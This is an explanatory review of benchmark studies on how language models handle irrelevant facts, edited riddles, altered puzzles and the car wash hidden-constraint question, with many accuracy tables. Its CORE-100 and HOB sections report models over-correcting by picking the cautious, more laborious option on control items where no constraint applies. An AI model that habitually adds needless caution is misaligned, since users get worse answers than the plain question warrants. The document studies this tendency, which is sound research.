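*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting clause to each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the modified questions were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the added clauses to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within chance error.

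In one rejected clause, the bags in a problem "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which leaves some doubt about which weight to use. In one that passed, four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which can't change the number of children.

GPT-4o's result matters most because this version was available when the original study came out. Its fall almost disappeared even though the model hadn't changed, so much of the effect must depend on which clauses the test contains. A test of 117 questions could have missed a real fall of 2 or 3 points, but not one of 30.

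The filtering may have removed misleading clauses along with ambiguous ones. A language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and a clause that one model recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. This mirrors the problem with tests made from models' failures. It is less of a worry because the falls were still within chance error when a second, more lenient model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though human judges would give a better answer.

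Some of the original mistakes don't look like reasonable guesses either. One GSM-NoOp question lists the current prices of school supplies Liam is buying, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what he should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

Older models also made mistakes when a problem included a fact that could not be mistaken for a hint. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one sentence to each of 100 problems, in many different versions. Some sentences were on the problem's topic, and others were off-topic, such as one giving a neighbour's shoe size. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems, 81% with an off-topic sentence and 63% with an on-topic one.

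The 95% is probably too high a baseline. The researchers had chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and the method that scored 95% on these solved only 60% of a wider set. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, and any rewording might have changed them. This doesn't explain the 18-point difference between on-topic and off-topic sentences, though.

### What a warning changes

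If models treat an extra fact as one the asker meant them to use, a warning that some facts may be irrelevant should help. Shi and colleagues told code-davinci-002 to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in the questions. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to irrelevant facts. On ordinary GSM8K problems, accuracy went from 60% to 59%, so the warning caused little over-correction.

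The benefit doesn't extend to every model. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found no consistent gain from a similar instruction with LLaMA-2-70B-chat. Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points when the model first rewrote the problem without the irrelevant parts. The model seems to have had trouble picking out the irrelevant sentence, and being told it could ignore that sentence helped only a little.

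Solved examples did not reliably help models ignore irrelevant facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight GSM-NoOp questions with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clause. Llama-3-8B's score stayed about the same, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

### Newer models

Models released since 2024 can still lose accuracy when a problem contains irrelevant facts. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added such facts to school problems in Bangla, and adding two lowered accuracy by about 20% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. If the facts were open to interpretation, as most of the generated clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* were, some of this drop may not reflect a failure to reason.

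*DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, describes one way to reduce the ambiguity. Some of its added facts give quantities of the object in the question but attach them to a different person or setting. A solver then has to track whose objects the question is about, but doesn't have to guess whether small ones count.

The amount of irrelevant material also affects accuracy. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of several open models on maths problems with 1 to 50 distractors.

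| Model | 1 distractor | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.0% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 74.5% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 44.0% |

The three Qwen3 models from 2025 scored about the same without distractors, but with 50 distractors the largest lost almost nothing while the smallest lost 16.5 points. Llama3.1-8B, from 2024, lost 30 points. Average maths accuracy was lower when the distractors were similar to the problem (80%) than when they had little in common with it (88%).

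Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are also more affected by distractors that resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), their accuracy fell and their working grew longer as this similarity increased. Longer distractors did not lengthen the working, so the extra working probably came from treating the distractors as useful information.

The effect seems to have shrunk for the strongest models when the added fact is plainly irrelevant. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that such facts lowered scores sharply, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most 2 points on the filtered questions in 2026. However, the two studies used different questions. GPT-4o also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the filtered questions, so much of the improvement may date from before 2025. A direct comparison with the 2024 results would require the original GSM-NoOp questions.

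## Riddles edited to have a literal answer

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how this is possible, and the usual answer is that Sunday is the name of the horse. If the cowboy leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday. But a solver who knows the original riddle may still answer that Sunday is the horse.

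This kind of edit changes the correct answer, unlike the clauses in GSM-NoOp. It keeps nearly all of the familiar wording, so the original and edited riddles form a matched pair. The heuristic is to give the answer that usually goes with the wording or, more loosely, to look for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle. It works on the original, which is the control item, and fails on the edited version, where the old answer is the lure.

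Someone who has never heard the riddle and takes questions at face value will answer the edited version correctly but get the original wrong. A solver who relies on remembering the original will do the reverse, so the same pair can expose opposite habits in different solvers.

### Thirty pairs of riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They built on work by Tomer Ullman, who found that vision models reported an optical illusion in pictures where the lines really did differ in length. Three of the riddles are below, slightly shortened, each paired with its edited version.

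| Genuine riddle | Usual answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has keys but can't open locks? | A piano | It can open locks | A locksmith |
| Six people each take one of six eggs from a basket. How is one egg still in the basket? | The last person took the basket with the egg in it | Five people take an egg | Nobody took the sixth egg |
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. How? | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They catch four fish | They are four people |

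Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times, always in a new conversation. The researchers prompted them for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine and three edited riddles on paper, with no time limit. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle.

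Each answer received two labels, one for whether it was correct and one for the kind of reasoning it used. Literal reasoning takes the question at face value, while inventive reasoning relies on wordplay or an unusual interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the models' answers and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 240.

| | Genuine riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
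| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: inventive reasoning | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: inventive reasoning | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models did 34 points worse on the edited riddles, and people did 30 points better. All nine models did worse. Both groups rightly used less inventive reasoning, which fell by 52 points among people and 33 among the models.

Models and people also made different kinds of mistakes. On the edited riddles, 90.8% of the models' wrong answers used inventive reasoning where none was needed. On the genuine riddles, 57.6% of people's wrong answers took the question literally. In the other 42%, people looked for a trick but picked a wrong one, so their low score on genuine riddles partly reflects how hard those riddles are to solve from scratch.

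This affects estimates of how often the models relied on the heuristic. The simple calculation from the first section would give 34%, but it assumes that the genuine and edited riddles are equally hard, and people's scores suggest that the genuine ones are much harder. Counting the inventive mistakes avoids this problem. The models got 49.3% of the edited riddles wrong, and 90.8% of those mistakes were inventive, so about 45% of all their answers to edited riddles were inventive but wrong.

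### What the models remembered

The models had probably seen many of the genuine riddles and their answers in training. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as a nearly exact match.

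All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. There were other riddles that no model could complete.

| Model | Riddles completed nearly exactly | Genuine riddles correct | Edited riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
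| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that completed more riddles from memory also solved more of the original versions, with a correlation of 0.88. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that completed the fewest had the three best scores on the edited versions.

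Comparing nine models could easily mislead, because they differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore also analysed individual riddles, adjusting for model strength and riddle difficulty. When a model's memory score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the edited version were 0.76 times as high. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of solving each version, its chance would be about 59% on the original and 43% on the edited one.

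If a model found a riddle's subject difficult, it should do worse on both versions, whereas if it were recalling the old answer, we would expect opposite effects on the two. The evidence is correlational, since nobody varied the models' training data. The test also measures memorisation of the question's wording, which is only a rough guide to whether a model has memorised the answer. Since the effect is moderate, a general tendency to treat riddles as if they contain tricks may explain much of the 34-point gap.

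A model that remembers a riddle doesn't always repeat its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly exact completions for the same share of the riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the edited versions and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35%. By the study's estimates, Gemini 3.1 Pro used inventive reasoning on 98% of the genuine riddles and 3% of the edited ones, a bigger drop than people showed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 98% and 78%.

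### Thinking, marking and odd questions

The two Gemini models in the study may have answered with extended thinking, although Fascendini and colleagues state that no model did. The researchers ran every model except Qwen3.5 at its default settings, and Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* lists thinking as on by default for both Gemini models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support the setting closest to no thinking. A lack of extended thinking would be an important limit of the study, because most of the strongest models can now think at length before replying.

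Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably had thinking turned on, which may be why it did so well. Thinking can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also has it on by default and got only 47% of the edited riddles right. The study doesn't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would have done with thinking turned on.

Fascendini and colleagues also changed the marking after the answers came in. Their preregistered plan was to accept one answer per riddle, because they assumed that the genuine riddles had only inventive solutions and the edited ones only literal solutions. Some answers didn't fit this assumption but still made sense. For example, if three girls share one umbrella and stay dry, the planned answer is that it isn't raining, but the umbrella could also be large.

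Even in the edited cowboy riddle, the old answer isn't strictly wrong, because a cowboy can ride into town on a horse named Sunday and leave on a Monday. The revised answer key accepts that answer.

The figures above use the revised key. With the original key, people score 36.7% instead of 50.5% on the genuine riddles, and 77.4% instead of 80.5% on the edited ones. The models do much worse on the edited riddles than on the genuine ones under either key, so the main result doesn't depend on the change.

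Some doubtful items remain. The only accepted date for "the end of Christmas" is 25 December, although for many people the season lasts until early January. Five of the 30 genuine riddles have literal answers even in the researchers' key. One describes something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't a cat, and the answer is a kitten.

Several of the edited riddles are also strange questions. In one, a girl is holding an open book and reading it, and the solver has to say how she is using it. In another, a boat is full of people and has more than one person on board, and the solver has to explain how that is possible. As with the small kiwis, a solver might reasonably suspect that the question has more than a literal meaning.

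People usually answered these questions correctly, so their oddness doesn't make them unanswerable. But each person saw a mix of genuine and edited riddles and could have noticed that some had no trick, while the models saw each question on its own. A fairer comparison would give people one riddle each, or show the models six in a row.

The scores for individual models are also imprecise because there are only 30 pairs. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 on the edited riddles runs from 20% to 43%, and for most of the others it is about 27 points wide. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, the ranking of the models is unreliable.

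When asked for a short answer, eight of the nine models often supplied a trick that the question didn't need, and models did this more with riddles they remembered well. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current language models have not achieved flexible reasoning, even if expecting a trick is a rational default. The results don't support that conclusion for language models in general, because Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to the edited riddles very well. The finding that strong scores on famous riddles partly reflect memory is better supported, since it doesn't depend on how the models compare with people.

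### Do reasoning models do better?

Earlier studies edited logic and maths puzzles in the same way and tested more models that think at length. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

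In the original puzzle, the chameleons can't all become the same colour. Divided by 3, the numbers of chameleons of each colour leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting subtracts one from two of the numbers and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a remainder just as subtracting one does, so all three remainders shift together and stay different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two numbers would be zero and their remainders would match.

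The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, so they can all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the remainder argument and never mentioned pairing the chameleons.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
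| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The last four models in the table are reasoning models. They did better on the easy versions than the other two models, but still worse than on the originals. In 22 of its 97 answers to the easy versions, o1 wrongly gave a solution almost identical to the one for the original puzzle.

The low scores are partly a result of how the edited riddles were selected. According to the instructions reproduced in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, the people writing the easy versions had to check that large models still gave the original riddle's answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. This is the selection effect described earlier for tests made from models' failures.

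Selection also affects Malek and colleagues' check for memorisation. They had a model rewrite 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, such as football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour. All nine models did better on the rewritten puzzles, by 5 to 19 points. But the researchers kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. They had therefore selected the original puzzles for failure and the rewritten ones for success, which would produce some gap even without memorisation.

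*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, and reasoning models again did better. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. The gap was 10 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 8 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each comparison is between two different models, so improvements other than reasoning could explain the gaps.

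Some of the changed puzzles are also ambiguous. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The expected answer is zero, because all the ants go the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered three-quarters, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. One of them explained that it was reading the sentence that way, so its answer looks like a mistake but comes from a sensible guess about the wording.

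*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) studies the same problem as *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), using famous probability paradoxes and modified versions of them. On average, models scored more than 20% lower on the modified versions. Models that didn't write out their reasoning did worst, though this is again a comparison between different models. Several models recommended switching, the well-known answer to one of the paradoxes, when the correct answer to the modified version was not to switch.

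Turning thinking on and off in the same model is a better test of whether it helps. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 altered questions based on ten puzzles.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Thinking mode lowered the scores of three models by 20 to 30 points and made no difference to the fourth. The prompt told the models to reason step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. There were only ten underlying puzzles, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

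The models often failed even when their answers initially took the changed words into account. Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the early part of each answer reflected the question's conditions. Qwen3-32B's answers did so 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off, yet the model solved far fewer puzzles with thinking on. In one question, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence for a growing population.

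Long thinking therefore gives a model more chances both to notice a change and to explain it away. Reasoning models may do better overall because they are usually newer and more capable, even though extra thinking can hurt on a particular puzzle. All four models in the table date from 2025, so the balance may differ for models from late 2026.

Making a model think less is a poor solution. Jang and colleagues also altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Cutting Qwen3-32B's thinking short raised its score on the altered problems from 30% to 51% but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

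## The car wash question and its matched pairs

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The heuristic here is that short trips are best made on foot. It works for a visit to a café or a post box, but for a trip to the car wash it gives the lure answer, "walk". Unlike the edited riddles, this question had no famous original, so the models that failed it were applying a rule that usually works.

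### One question, 53 models and 10,000 people

The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the post drew 943 comments there, and Ryan Allen later published code for testing other models on the question.

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, ran a bigger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 never were, including GPT-5.2 and Claude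 Sonnet 4.5.

Some of the right answers came with reasons unrelated to needing the car at the car wash. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", with the explanation that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. All ten later runs gave the same explanation, but the answer was "walk" each time.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question through Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments online, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that only seven of the 53 models did better than the average person. But a model's score is how often that model answers correctly. The survey asked each person only once, so its figure is the share of people who answered correctly, and some people might be right every time while others never are.

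Careless answers could also explain much of the survey result. If everyone who chose "walk" had clicked at random, about as many people would have chosen "drive" by chance, and only 43% of people would have worked out the answer. A control question, such as whether to walk or drive to a café 50 metres away, would have helped show how many people were reading carefully.

Another complaint was that the question is unclear because it never states where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky describes such challenges as tests of whether a model can tell what a user means. The ambiguity may excuse a few of the answers, but most of the wrong ones in Opper's test were about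 saving time and fuel and didn't suggest that the car was anywhere but at home.

### Two reasons for answering "drive"

A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to get to the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious or laborious option whenever a practical question might have a catch. This ambiguity led Li and colleagues to rework *The Model Says Walk*, which they first released in March 2026.

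The standard control item changes the errand from washing the car to picking up a car wash gift card. A person can carry a gift card home, so walking is now the sensible choice. A model that habitually answers "drive" will get this version wrong.

The revised paper scores each model on both versions. Let pA be the share of answers that choose the non-heuristic option when the hidden constraint is active, as in the original question. Let pR be the share that choose the same option after the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

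S = pA − pR

A model's accuracy is pA on the conflict items and 1 − pR on the control items. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy:

(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

On the pairs in the revised paper, GPT-5.4 has a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31. Its selectivity is therefore 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 1.61 / 2, or about 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. It ranks first of ten models on the conflict items but fourth on the pairs, because it took the cautious option in 18% of its answers to the control items.

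A model that always follows the heuristic, one that always rejects it, and one that guesses all have a selectivity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

### Changing the distance

The March version began with a closer look at the original question in six open models, and the revised version uses seven. Open models let researchers read off the probability of each answer directly. Li and colleagues calculated a score for each question:

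s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. In the March version, the average scores for a distance of 100 metres ranged from +2.2, where "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", to +13.8, where it is about a million times as likely. All six models gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one for every wording of the question.

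The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model should choose "drive" at every distance for the car wash, but switch from "walk" to "drive" for the coffee shop as the distance grows.

In all six models, the car wash scores followed the same S-shaped curve as the coffee shop scores. The models recommended walking to wash the car until the distance reached roughly a kilometre.

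| Model | Score at 10 m | Distance at which "drive" takes over | Average difference between car wash and coffee shop scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | 800 m | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.9 | 2 km | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.8 | 1 km | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.0 | 1.5 km | −7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | 1 km | −13.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | 3 km | −1.9 |

Li and colleagues described this as a rule that is approximately independent of context. That description seems too strong, because the negative numbers in the last column mean that every model leaned further towards "drive" for the car wash than for the coffee shop, Qwen3.5-27B by a wide margin. The errand affected their answers, but too little to outweigh a short distance.

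In another experiment, the researchers reversed the meaning of one part of the question at a time. Reversing the distance shifted the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as reversing the goal. A solver that understood the errand would base its answer on the goal, regardless of the distance.

These scores measure the answer a model favours before it has written any reasoning. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The March version's claim that the same rule explained the failures of larger commercial models was therefore only an inference.

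### Five hundred questions about hidden constraints

To find out whether other heuristics caused similar mistakes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions. In these questions, four heuristics, which favour whatever is nearer, faster, cheaper or more suitable-sounding, conflict with five kinds of unstated constraint. For instance, someone wants to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs as quickly as possible and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers. Carrying it alone would avoid waiting for movers, but the safe is too heavy for one person to carry.

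The set has 132 basic questions and 132 paired versions without the constraint. The remaining 236 include questions with stronger or weaker cues, questions with more or less explicit constraints, and 30 extra controls. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and Qwen3-32B graded all 70,000 answers.

Under the strict scoring rule, a model got credit for a question only if all ten answers were correct. This makes scores look low even when a model is mostly right, because a model that answers correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. GPT-5.4 answered correctly in 81.7% of trials but passed only 65.8% of the questions.

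The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 74.6%. The March version cited the lack of any score above 75% as evidence that models systematically follow heuristics. But these scores include the control items, where following the heuristic is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 84.5% of the basic questions and only 60.3% of their paired versions, so in many of its failures it didn't follow the heuristic when it should have.

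Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the paired versions than on the basic questions. On average, the models passed 69.2% of the basic questions and 50.9% of the paired versions. Li and colleagues had called this a conservative bias in March and warned that scores on the conflict items alone overstate how well a model reasons.

They interpreted the two exceptions, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, as consistent with genuine reasoning because both did better once the constraint was gone. But a model that simply follows the heuristic will also do better when the heuristic is right. GPT-OSS-120B passed only 44.4% of the basic questions, the lowest score of the 14, so following the heuristic is the likelier explanation.

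Some of the pairs were also poorly matched. The control for the gun safe question replaces the safe with a desk lamp and drops the choice between carrying the object and hiring movers. Under its answer key, carrying the lamp is better, but either option is acceptable. Recommending help with the lamp is overcautious, but it isn't wrong in the way that trying to lift the safe alone would be.

### CORE-100

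For the revised paper, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a new set of 400 questions based on 100 everyday scenarios. In each scenario, the conflict item and its control differ by one fact, which decides whether the constraint applies. Two further versions of each conflict item add a clause. One states the constraint, and the other adds emphasis without stating it.

Claude helped draft and repair the texts, and people decided which scenarios to keep. Five raters from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each item. The researchers dropped scenarios where the constraint was debatable or only probable. Of the 100 scenarios in the first round, 54 passed, and two more rounds of repairs and new candidates supplied the other 46.

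Human ratings rather than model failures determined which questions entered the set, so no model in the comparison is at a disadvantage from having been used to select them.

The researchers registered their rules and analysis code on 10 July 2026, and fixed each batch of scenarios before running the tested models on it. They recorded the changes they made later. For example, after the questions had been rated for how natural they sounded, the researchers lowered the minimum score from 4 to 3. They also cut the number of people who checked each pair from five to two, but required both to agree. Seventeen of the scenarios had also been in an earlier pilot. Without those 17, every model's score on the conflict items was still 4 to 11 points above its balanced accuracy.

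On the final set, the raters chose the non-heuristic option in 96.5% of answers to the conflict items and 9.8% of answers to the controls. These figures overstate people's accuracy, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. A new group of raters would probably agree with the answer key less often.

### Ten models on the matched pairs

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. They had to choose one of two options, so a simple program could read their answers without another model acting as grader.

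| | pA (conflict) | pR (control) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 |
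| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |

On average, the models got 6% of the conflict answers and 22% of the control answers wrong. Their most common mistake was therefore over-correction. All ten did worse on the controls, so subtracting the conflict score from the control score, as in the first section, would give a negative estimate of how often they used the heuristic.

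The March paper's main conclusion was that models follow a salient cue and overlook the constraint. On CORE-100, in contrast, most models satisfied the constraint nearly every time it applied, and often acted as if it applied when it didn't.

The pairs also change the ranking. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth on the conflict items to second on selectivity, while GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked like a genuine reasoner in March, came eighth. The first five models are clearly ahead of Llama 4 Scout, but they are too close to each other for their exact order to mean much. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of a control score near 85% is between 3 and 4 percentage points, and asking each question seven times reduces it little because models usually repeat their choice.

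Based on each model's most frequent answer to each question, Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 scenarios and chose the cautious option in both versions of the other 19. Llama 4 Scout got both right in 41 scenarios, chose the cautious option both times in 39, and followed the heuristic both times in 19, so it often made both kinds of mistake.

A wrong answer to a control is usually a milder mistake than a wrong answer to a conflict item. Walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, but driving 50 metres for a gift card only wastes a little effort. The answer keys for the controls reflect what people preferred, and the raters chose the cautious option about one time in ten. They also rated the controls less natural than the conflict items, with averages of 3.3 to 3.6 in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2. An odd question may lead a model to answer as if there were a catch,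 as some of the edited riddles could.

These considerations excuse part of the over-correction. They don't explain why models differ so much on the same questions.

### Where models still miss the constraint

The remaining failures on the conflict items are concentrated in questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination.

| Hidden constraint | Scenarios | pA (conflict) | pR (control) |
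|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be there | 16 | 0.729 | 0.188 |
| Capability: the chosen means can't do the job | 22 | 0.923 | 0.206 |
| Validity: a precondition fails | 21 | 0.995 | 0.215 |
| Scope: the service doesn't cover the need | 24 | 0.996 | 0.214 |
| Procedure: a step or time is wrong | 17 | 0.997 | 0.280 |

Presence scenarios make up 16% of the set but account for about 69% of wrong conflict answers. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in 47% of its answers to presence scenarios and in all of its answers to the other 84 scenarios. Llama 4 Scout was right only 28% of the time on presence scenarios and also did poorly on capability scenarios, at 64%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence scenarios right.

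The breakdown is exploratory and covers only 16 scenarios. Still, presence was also the hardest of the five constraints in HOB, where the average pass rate was 44.4% under the strict rule. One possible reason is that these questions never mention moving the object. Someone who asks about a car wash 50 metres away seems to be asking about their own journey, whereas asking about a sofa draws attention to its weight.

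The car wash question was a poor guide to how models handle hidden constraints in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it in all ten runs of Opper's test, yet got 94% of the CORE-100 conflict answers right, and 69% even on presence, the constraint that the car wash question tests. GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly in one of ten runs, but was right 87% of the time on CORE-100. *BrainBench* (2026), which uses the presence constraint for one category of a larger set of brainteasers, points out that the original test is a single question.

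Models that missed a constraint usually gave answers that satisfied it once the question mentioned it. Stating the constraint explicitly raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the conflict items by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 11. The comparison clause, which only added emphasis, changed no model's score by more than about 2 points.

This qualifies another result from March. On HOB, questions with a slight hint, such as emphasis on "my car", had an average pass rate of 74.5%, compared with 59.2% for questions without one. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that models know the relevant facts but fail to use them unprompted. The CORE-100 results also indicate that models have this knowledge, but suggest that they need to be given the missing fact and that emphasising part of the question is not enough.

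### Prompts that seemed to help

Several researchers tried to fix the failure by changing the instructions. In February, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before making a recommendation. The model correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials, compared with none when it had only the question. When Jo instead gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20.

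The model's written description of the task seems to have made the difference between success and failure. In all 17 successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. But there were no control items to test whether a format that makes the car the subject of the task could also lead a model to recommend driving when the car isn't needed.

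The improvement was also fragile. A follow-up in March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same format on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model got all 100 trials right. When the format was part of an interview-coaching program's instructions, which were more than 60 lines long, the model got none of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

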